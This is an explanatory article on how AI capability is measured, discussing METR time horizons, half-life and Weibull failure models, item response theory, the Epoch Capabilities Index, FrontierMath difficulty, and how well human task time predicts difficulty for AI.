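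An agent's ability to repair errors can matter as much as its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. Without repairs, half of all runs are lost within about 44 steps. If the agent also has a 50% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, it takes about 270 steps for half of the runs to be lost, even though the agent makes new errors just as often.

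### A half-life for AI systems

METR's tasks don't come divided into steps, but they do have human times. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life:

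chance of success = 0.5^(human time ÷ 50% horizon)

A system that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by continuing, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If the system has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six AI systems and judged by eye that it fitted about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He called for a proper statistical test. It is also hard to choose between the two curves using other data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies both to a collection of mathematical programming problems and finds that they rank AI models in nearly the same order.

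The half-life curve fitted METR's human contractors less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better than AI systems at correcting their earlier mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human results combine people of different ability, and on the longest tasks the successes would come mainly from the most able.

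### Testing the half-life with the 80% horizon

If a system's failure rate is constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. A system with an 80% chance of getting through one stretch of work has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% chance of getting through three. More exactly, the ratio should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in METR's original study, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

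The error was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. On the first suite, METR put its 50% horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. Measured 80% horizons are typically shorter than implied. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope of the success curves in the original study as roughly 0.6, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.20.

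Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in February 2026, after another researcher refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last. This distribution has an extra number, *k*, that lets the failure rate change. A *k* of 1 means the rate is constant, and a *k* below 1 means it falls as a task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that *k* was below 1 for every AI system, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

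| Assumption | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 93 minutes |
| METR's curve with the average slope | 0.20 | 58 minutes |
| Weibull distribution with *k* = 0.6 | 0.15 | 44 minutes |
| METR's curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.09 | 27 minutes |

A falling failure rate accounts for much but not all of the gap. Ord said he was puzzled that the estimate of *k* for Claude Opus 4.5 was close to those for other AI systems. He had expected a lower value, closer to that of humans, which would have explained the rest of the gap.

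The remainder may be mostly noise, since METR's estimate for this system has a very wide margin of error. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared METR's method, which gives each system its own slope, with one that gives all systems the same slope. The common slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. It also gives every system the same ratio of 80% to 50% horizon, so METR's data offer little reason to believe that any one system's ratio is truly exceptional. The general shortfall below 0.32 is harder to dismiss as noise because it appears in many systems.

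The most likely cause is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a system has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is just under two hours and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, even though the failure rate is constant within every task. The difficult tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, and nearly all the successes at long lengths come from the easy tasks. Ord had described this effect in a footnote to his original paper.

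The running-total experiment, in which models got worse as they went on, is compatible with the Weibull fit, which seems to suggest that they get better. METR's curves compare success on different tasks and don't track when a run goes wrong, so the failure rate could fall across tasks even while it rises within each run.

Repair is a weaker explanation for the ratio. In the example with contaminated runs, repairs make the 50% length six times longer, but the 80% length is still about a third of the 50% length. Repair would lower the ratio only if it were easier in long tasks than in short ones, which is possible because a longer task may offer more ways around an obstacle. Another possible explanation is that every task has some difficulty unrelated to its length, such as understanding the instructions, which would hurt most on short tasks.

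### One impossible step

The chain formula is also compatible with a system that fails only on subtasks it can't yet do and never slips at random. The online post *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* treats the failure rate as the share of possible subtasks that a system can't yet do. If that share is 2%, and a task consists of *n* subtasks drawn at random, the chance that the system can do all of them is 0.98ⁿ. This falls to about one half at 34 subtasks, as it would for a system that can do every subtask but slips 2% of the time. On this view, tasks that take humans longer are harder for the system mainly because they are more likely to include a subtask it can't do. Progress comes more from learning new subtasks, through training on similar ones, than from making fewer random slips.

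Both accounts can produce the same success curve, so the most direct way to tell them apart is to run the same task repeatedly, as a commenter on the post pointed out. If failures were random slips at a rate that depended only on task length, six runs of a task at the 50% horizon would all succeed or all fail about 3% of the time. For GPT-5, METR found that all runs ended the same way on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. This is strong evidence that the failures aren't just random slips at a rate set by length. It doesn't prove that the failed tasks contain an impossible step, because a system with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs more than half the time. Luck also plays some part, since the other tasks had mixed results.

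Where runs fail would also be informative, because an impossible step should stop every run at the same point, while random slips should be scattered. Rahman and colleagues found that most failures began with errors in reasoning and planning, and that invalid actions, though more common, mostly resulted from earlier errors. This fits a lack of competence better than carelessness, but it doesn't show whether the same agent would fail at the same point again.

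Researchers could also give the system the correct result of the step it failed and let it continue. A system that failed because of one impossible step would usually finish, while a system prone to slips could still fail later in the task. Another test is to build long tasks entirely from steps that the system can do. Sinha and colleagues did this with the running total, and their models still failed, so slips alone can make a system fail a long task. But METR excludes tasks that are long only because they are repetitive, so its long tasks are more likely to contain something new.

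## Estimating difficulty from which systems succeed and fail

If an AI system fails a task because of one step it can't do, the task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Item response theory, the method behind the AI difficulty scale, instead estimates difficulty using only which systems succeeded and which failed at each task. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

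### Four systems and five tasks

Suppose four AI systems attempt the same five tasks, once each.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| System B | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 3 |
| System C | yes | no | yes | no | no | 2 |
| System D | no | yes | no | no | no | 1 |

System A looks strongest and tasks 4 and 5 look hardest, but these two judgments depend on each other. A success is better evidence of ability if the task is hard, and a task counts as hard if able systems fail it. The simplest way to estimate both together is a formula by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

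success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The log-odds of success are ability minus difficulty, so a system has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. For example, a system with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance at difficulty 0 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. METR's success curve has the same shape, but METR places each task on the scale by timing people on it.

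A program can start with every ability and difficulty at zero and adjust them until the formula makes the actual results as probable as possible. For this table, with the average difficulty set to zero, the abilities of systems A to D are 1.94, 0.61, −0.61 and −1.94. Tasks 1 and 2 have a difficulty of −1.57, task 3 has 0, and tasks 4 and 5 have 1.57. System A's predicted chances of success on the five tasks are 97%, 97%, 87%, 59% and 59%, which add up to four successes, the same as its actual total. The predicted and actual totals also match for every other system and every task. The formula treats System B's failure on task 3 and its success on the harder task 5 as luck.

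When every system attempts every task, Rasch's formula ranks the systems by the number of tasks they solved, so simple counting would give the same ranking. The method becomes useful when results are missing. Suppose System E attempts only tasks 1 and 2, System F attempts only tasks 4 and 5, and each solves one, so both score 50%. If the task difficulties are unchanged, System E has an ability of −1.57 and System F has an ability of 1.57, not far below System A.

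A task that no system solves has no best-fitting difficulty, because a higher value always fits the failures better. Liu and colleagues therefore left out the cybersecurity challenges that every system had failed.

Tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter version of the formula gives each task a slope as well as a difficulty:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

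A system whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty has a 73% chance of success if the slope is 1 and an 88% chance if the slope is 2. If the slope is zero, every system has a 50% chance, so the results provide no information about ability.

Estimating difficulty this way doesn't require timing people. It also allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, as they clearly did for GPT-5, whereas METR's curve treats them alike. Nguyen and Fithian combined the two approaches. They predicted each task's difficulty from the time people take to complete it, then used the systems' results to adjust that prediction, both for the family of similar tasks and for the task itself.

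### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. It uses a model's score on a benchmark in place of the model's chance of success on a task, because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses 59 benchmarks and rates 264 models. Epoch ran 13 of the benchmarks itself, took scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and took scores for the other 14, mostly older ones, from the companies that developed the models. Companies may report only flattering results, which is one reason Epoch also uses sources that publish every result. METR's time horizons are among the 59 inputs, so the index depends partly on how long tasks take people.

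Epoch adjusts some scores before using them. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so Epoch rescales the scores to make 25% zero, which turns 70% into 60%. It also corrects for problems known to be faulty. These made up 43% of the original version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, so a score of 57% counts as perfect and 50% counts as about 88%. If a model has several settings, such as low and high effort, the index uses its best score on each benchmark. Models with fewer than four scores don't get a rating.

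A model tested on two benchmarks links them. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither was tested on the other's benchmark. A third model, released between those two, scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's ability is 2.2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 below the hard one's, so the new model is 4.4 units above the old one. An estimate that relied on a single linking model would be fragile, so Epoch AI fits all the scores at once. In the paper that introduced the method, it had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

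The scale has no zero or unit of its own. For example, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would change no predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. These two ratings therefore have no margin of error, and the margin for any other model measures the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model's rating must rise by about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models rated close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range. Any benchmark becomes uninformative near its maximum score. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of the index. One possible score for an imagined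 future system gave a rating of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75, while a score of 95% gave 176 with an uncertainty of 4.

A model's rating can change even if nobody tests it again. If new models of middling ability do well on a benchmark that had seemed hard, its estimated difficulty falls, and older models get less credit for their scores on it. New results for GPT-5 can shift the whole scale, because GPT-5 is fixed at 150. Epoch AI also keeps adding benchmarks. Its *Overview*, from an earlier edition, lists 41. It is therefore safest to compare ratings from the same edition.

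The choice of benchmarks also affects the ratings. Epoch AI points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Standard item response theory avoids this problem because it uses individual questions.

### Difficulty labels assigned by people

People can also grade a task's difficulty before any AI system attempts it, as mathematicians do for competition problems. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* uses such ratings to sort problems on a scale from 2 to 9. The last problem on each day of the International Mathematical Olympiad is usually the hardest. The easiest of these get an 8, and average ones get a 9.

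FrontierMath's tiers are labels of this kind. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research mathematics. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* breaks the difficulty of a mathematics problem into background knowledge, creativity and execution, which is roughly the number of steps needed to work out the answer. Language models already had extraordinarily broad knowledge and had become good at long calculations, so creativity was the main remaining barrier. A single label doesn't separate these components, even though a problem that is hard for people because it needs obscure knowledge may be easy for a language model.

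The tiers roughly matched the order in which systems first solved problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled 127 runs by many systems. Systems solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once across those runs, and the share was higher in the lower tiers. After testing GPT-5 Pro, Epoch AI counted only nine of the 48 Tier 4 problems (19%) as solved by any system. The two figures come from different collections of runs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

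The gap was smaller for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. On the problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen, Epoch AI reported a score of 42% for Tiers 1–3. The model scored higher on the Tier 4 portion of those problems, though it contained only 20.

Systems can also reach an answer without the insight on which a problem's difficulty rating was based. The FrontierMath mathematician Elliot Glazer reported in *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* that most early "solutions" to Tier 3 problems, and many to Tier 2 problems, came from heuristic shortcuts. Requiring a single checkable answer may encourage such shortcuts. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by someone who has helped select competition problems, reports that creative problems with numerical answers are surprisingly hard to write.

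Faulty problems complicate the comparison further. In 2025, Epoch assumed that at most 10% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the 2026 update corrected 123 problems and removed five, about 43% of the total. The share that no system had solved in 2025 was also 43%. These may not be the same problems, but a problem with a wrong official answer looks the same in the results as one that is too hard for every system, so some problems probably seemed out of reach only because their official answers were wrong.

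On individual questions, human ratings match AI difficulty much less well. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems from the answers of 35 models. The rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was only 0.34. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between human and AI difficulty on most of its datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, some human measures were even negatively correlated with AI difficulty. Human labels are therefore more useful for broad distinctions, such as between undergraduate and research mathematics, than for ranking similar questions.

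The questions that people get wrong also differ from those that models get wrong, so bad ratings aren't the whole explanation. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested people and models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human answers were wrong. A manual inspection found no single reason.

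### A scale without a unit

Epoch AI gives its ratings a practical meaning by converting them back into expected scores. For example, a rating of 150 corresponds to 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Another approach is to compare systems with familiar models. On the scale of the original paper, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This helps people who know those models, but they can't use it to work out what a future system two such steps beyond GPT-5 could do.

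Epoch also describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Equal steps on the scale represent equal changes in log-odds on any given benchmark, but they may not represent equal gains in capability. With a slope of 1, one unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 73%, or from 1% to 2.7%, and these are equal improvements by the formula's definition.

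A different way of writing Rasch's formula makes the problem clearer. Let *A* be exp(ability) and *D* be exp(difficulty). The formula then becomes:

success = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

This version makes the same predictions, but a system that gains 0.69 units of ability each year on the original scale doubles its *A* each year. Progress is steady on one scale and exponential on the other, and no test result can show which is correct. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes a similar point about the index and METR's time horizons. It calls their charts essentially the same picture with a transformed axis and concludes that neither really measures AI capability. That conclusion is too strong if the aim is to rank systems or predict their benchmark scores, since neither task requires a natural unit. The objection is much stronger against treating the size of a gap between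 systems as a fact about capability.

### Hard for which systems?

AI difficulty is relative to the systems that have attempted a task, so it can change when new systems are tested. Epoch AI thinks its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet. AI difficulty also depends on the tools that systems can use. In the FrontierMath analysis of 2025, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. It was the only system that could search the web, and some of the problems depend on obscure results that a search might find.

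The estimates are otherwise fairly stable. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated the difficulty of mathematics and coding questions from the results of 12 models, then repeated the calculation 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The average correlation with the original estimates was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. This is a weak test, because each new estimate shared 11 of its models with the original. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* used a better test, checking its estimates against the Qwen3 models, which it had not used to produce them. The models' accuracy fell consistently as the estimated difficulty rose.

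The same problems also tend to be hard for different systems. Epoch AI divided its FrontierMath runs into six groups, mostly by system. Of the 165 problems solved by any group, 140 were solved by at least two. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had solved. But all of these systems were language models, and most could have learned from similar data. A system built or trained in a very different way could change the order of difficulty.

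### One dimension or several

A single ability number works only if systems that are better at one thing tend to be better at others, which they usually are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with correlations nearly as high across subjects as within them. But part of this agreement comes from the spread of release dates. A 2025 model will outrank one from 2019 on almost any benchmark, even if the skills it tests have little in common with those on other benchmarks.

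Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then looks for another sum uncorrelated with the first. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it resembles a general ability. The second was only borderline distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at using software to do tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The paper called it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The rest of the variation was consistent with noise, although many scores were missing and the analysis filled them in from similar models.

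The errors in the original index paper follow the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its rating predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. On average, the ratings accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Epoch calculated the ratings from those same scores, so the 81% figure measures how well one number summarises the data rather than how well it predicts new results.

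Other researchers have found different numbers of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with a 2023 study by Ilić, which found one. It attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. A set of tests that leaves out a skill can't reveal a dimension for it.

Even a dominant dimension may be what Epoch calls "deep", meaning that one underlying ability improves performance on everything, or "contingent", meaning that developers improve many separate abilities together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's concentration on coding didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. If that explanation is right, the index could become less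 informative as developers specialise. Epoch already publishes separate ratings for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general rating despite being very capable in its field.

The single dimension fails most clearly when people are compared with models, because no single ranking of difficulty can fit both. Most people do nearly perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026) therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, labeled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. A strong ability can make up for a weak one, and each benchmark has its own weight for each ability.

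The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than a single axis did. But the data included people and puzzles that are easy for them, so this doesn't show that four axes are needed to describe AI models alone. Estimating four axes also takes more data than exists. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and at first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed on the axes only with added assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic capabilities, which changed the estimates of when AI systems would overtake those groups.

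## How closely human time tracks difficulty for AI

Average success across AI systems is a rough measure of how hard a task is for them. Kwa and colleagues found that human time predicted it well on METR's original suite, with the logarithm of human time accounting for 83% of the variation in success between tasks. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000, and almost any sensible measure would rank choosing a file name as easier than an eight-hour research problem. Tasks whose lengths differ only by a factor of five or ten are harder to rank.

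### A plateau between two and 30 minutes

METR fits its success curve by assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in METR's current suite. They replaced the straight line relating the logarithm of human time to difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others but never fall. They used the same curve for all 26 systems.

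Their second version added item response theory, with separate adjustments for each task family and each task:

difficulty = *f*(human time) + family effect + task effect

Here *f* is the shared curve.

A flexible curve nearly always fits the data used to draw it better than a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions of the curve on tasks they had held back. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held back once. They kept each family in a single group so that a system's results on one variant of a task couldn't be used to predict its results on another. They scored the predictions on 12 measures, and both versions did better than the straight line on all of them. For most individual systems the difference was within the margin of error, so the evidence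 comes mainly from pooling all 26 systems.

The fitted curve rises fairly steadily up to two minutes of human time, is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes, and then rises again. On average, a 25-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI than a three-minute task. A rise in a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a smaller gain than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

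The plateau mostly affects the estimates for systems of the GPT-4 era, which had horizons between two and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these systems lie outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. Where difficulty barely changes with task length, a small change in success rate moves the 50% point a long way. This may help to explain why the horizon of one version of GPT-4 more than halved when METR changed task suites. For the strongest systems, the straight line and both flexible versions give nearly the same success curves.

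Two features of the suite may contribute to the plateau. First, if the time people spend reading instructions and submitting answers varies from task to task, human time is a poor guide to the work itself in tasks of a few minutes. Second, Kwa and colleagues noticed that success drops abruptly between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST ones, so some of the steep rise before the plateau may reflect the switch from one set of tasks to the other.

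Nguyen and Fithian also examined how often all of a system's runs on the same task had the same outcome. If runs were independent, with the chance of success given by the straight-line fit, this would happen for about 60% of the sets of runs. It happened for 83%, so the true chances on individual tasks must often be much closer to zero or 100% than the fit suggests. The pattern that METR found for GPT-5 near its horizon is therefore common across the suite. Six runs of one task also provide much less information than single runs of six different tasks, which is why the second version of the analysis gives repeated runs less weight.

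### Horizons as ability scores

Nguyen and Fithian proposed two tests of whether a difference in time horizons is meaningful. The first, which they call predictiveness, applies when System B has a much longer horizon than System A. If human time predicts difficulty over that range, B should do clearly better than A both on tasks as long as A's horizon and on tasks as long as B's. If the two do about equally well, B's longer horizon exaggerates its lead.

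One way to check how closely human time tracks difficulty for AI is to plot each task's estimated difficulty against its human time and compare the fitted curve with a reference line. If the curve is as steep as the line, human time accounts for as much of the variation in difficulty as everything else combined. METR's task suite meets this standard as a whole, but not for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes.

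The second test, comparability, is whether equal ratios of human time mean equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian charted each system's predicted success on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Most of the lines are well apart, but those for four and 15 minutes almost touch. So a system whose horizon rises from four minutes to 15 has improved only slightly on tasks of any length.

Both tests assume that the tasks represent real work, that one ability number per system and one difficulty number per task are enough, and that the human times are sound. Critics such as Witkin mostly dispute these assumptions, so passing the tests wouldn't answer their objections.

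Most surprisingly, Nguyen and Fithian matched METR's horizons very closely without converting ability to minutes. They rescaled the leading systems' abilities from their second version to fit METR's chart as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons, a visibly closer match than the horizons from their own analysis.

This happened because a system's ability score depends on its results across the whole suite, so a plateau in one part of the range hardly affects it. The plateau matters only when someone converts the score into minutes. METR's horizons therefore behave much like ability scores labelled in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that if the relation between human time and difficulty is bent, people shouldn't call these figures time horizons, though they may still be useful measures of ability.

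### Estimating human time from AI results

If human time and AI difficulty are closely related, researchers can also use AI results to estimate how long a task would take a person. Liu and colleagues designed BRIDGE to do this because timing people on every new benchmark is slow and expensive. They combined results from METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), GDPval (work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (cybersecurity challenges). They then used item response theory to place the difficulty of every task on one scale.

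METR's tasks already had human times, which allowed Liu and colleagues to fit a conversion line:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line relating task difficulty to human time accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26, so a task three units harder would take a person about 11.5 times as long. The line also provided estimates of human time for tasks that nobody had timed.

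The method was checked on Cybench, which records how long the first human solution to each challenge took. The estimate was between half and twice the recorded time for 92.3% of the challenges, but the estimates explained only 45% of the variation in time between challenges. The check left out every challenge that all the systems had failed, so it didn't test the method on the hardest ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's typical time estimate rose with the time category that human annotators had assigned. Its estimates matched these categories better than those of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were asked to estimate the times from the task descriptions. The two models' estimates tended to cluster together, which made longer tasks hard to tell apart.

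BRIDGE estimated a horizon of roughly two hours for the best system and ranked Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original suite was more than twice as long, though the interval included two hours. The newest system with METR results in the BRIDGE data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the BRIDGE estimates for later systems depend entirely on the conversion line also holding for other benchmarks.

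The trend Liu and colleagues report, a doubling about every six months, is only partly independent of METR's, because the conversion line comes from METR's human times. They present it as independent support, but their theoretical argument for a straight line also assumes that METR's exponential trend is correct. The line's close fit to the 170 tasks is better evidence than this argument, since it doesn't depend on how fast systems improve.

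A conversion curve that flattens in the middle, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found, would make some of these estimates much less precise. If all tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, we can't tell from a task's difficulty where in that range it falls. A straight line through the middle of the plateau would give all of them about eight minutes, which is four times too long for a two-minute task and about four times too short for a 30-minute task. The estimates for both SWE-bench Verified and GDPval cluster between four and 15 minutes, where this problem would be worst. Estimates for tasks that take people several hours would be less affected, because difficulty rises with human time again there.

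### Videos, freelance work and computer screens

All of METR's timed tasks involve software or research. In July 2025, METR looked at existing benchmarks from other fields to find out whether time horizons made sense there. It judged the relation between task length and difficulty too weak if most systems' success curves had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only 28%.

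Video understanding didn't meet this standard. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By METR's extrapolation, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. To check whether long irrelevant passages were hiding the effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Doubling the length of those parts lowered success by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero.

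METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't require many more steps than a question about a short one. Video length can also differ from the time a person needs to answer, since someone who can skip through an hour-long video may find the answer in a few minutes. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against using human time to measure difficulty for AI.

Price was no better as a substitute. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real fees, the fee for a job didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, the problems that take people longer were much harder for AI, and this relation was even stronger than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that these longer problems are also harder in other ways. Human time can therefore predict difficulty well without being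 its main cause.

In early 2025, the best AI performance on computer use lagged about two years behind the best performance on software, mathematics and science questions. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark where systems see and operate a computer screen, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking precisely takes a person almost no time, so human time doesn't reflect how difficult it is for AI. Inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation for the lag, because systems also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of web pages as text.

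The human times in this study were rough estimates. For problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, METR assumed that the longest took five times as long as the shortest. For OSWorld, it used the length of demonstrations and adjusted for how often people failed. The individual horizons are therefore uncertain, but rough timing alone is unlikely to explain a 40- to 100-fold gap between fields.

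### Written tasks from ordinary jobs

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found the weakest relation between task length and difficulty in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a much broader study of work. They started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They kept tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, and wrote 12,078 examples covering 6,648 of those tasks. Each example included all the information needed to answer it.

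The study covered 41 language models. Five of them answered each example, using no more than 700 words. People with experience of the job estimated how long the task would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 60% of answers scored at least 7.

Mertens and colleagues found that AI success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, enough to take a 60% success rate down to about 53%. When they re-estimated the relation for METR's original data, the same increase lowered the log-odds by 1.08, which would take 60% down to 34%.

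METR measures slopes per doubling, while Mertens and colleagues measure them per tenfold increase, which is about 3.3 doublings.

| Data | Slope per doubling of human time | Success on a task ten times as long, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, average for individual systems | 0.60 | 17% |
| METR's tasks, as re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 | 34% |
| METR's cut-off for a meaningful horizon | 0.25 | 40% |
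| Ordinary jobs, steepest group of occupations | 0.12 | 50% |
| Ordinary jobs, all tasks | 0.08 | 53% |

The slope for ordinary jobs was less than a third of METR's cut-off. In 11 of the 22 groups of occupations, including legal work and production, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was only 0.29 per tenfold increase, or 0.09 per doubling, even in computer and mathematical jobs, which most closely match METR's subject matter, so a difference in subject matter can't be the whole explanation.

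Mertens and colleagues considered several other explanations for the gap. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data made little difference. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the slope, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Combining systems of different ability can also flatten a curve, but the curves for single systems were shallow too. They favour the explanation that METR's software tasks are more deterministic, while ordinary jobs involve a wider mix of knowledge and often have no single correct result.

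The survey's design may also have removed some of what makes long work hard. If a report takes a person two days mostly because they have to gather facts, a prompt that supplies those facts leaves a much shorter job. The systems also didn't have to operate software, manage files or deal with other people over many exchanges. METR's automatic tests can expose hidden faults in a program, but a worker reading a short answer may miss the faults in it. The study is strong evidence that human time is a poor guide to success on self-contained written tasks, but weaker evidence about whole jobs.

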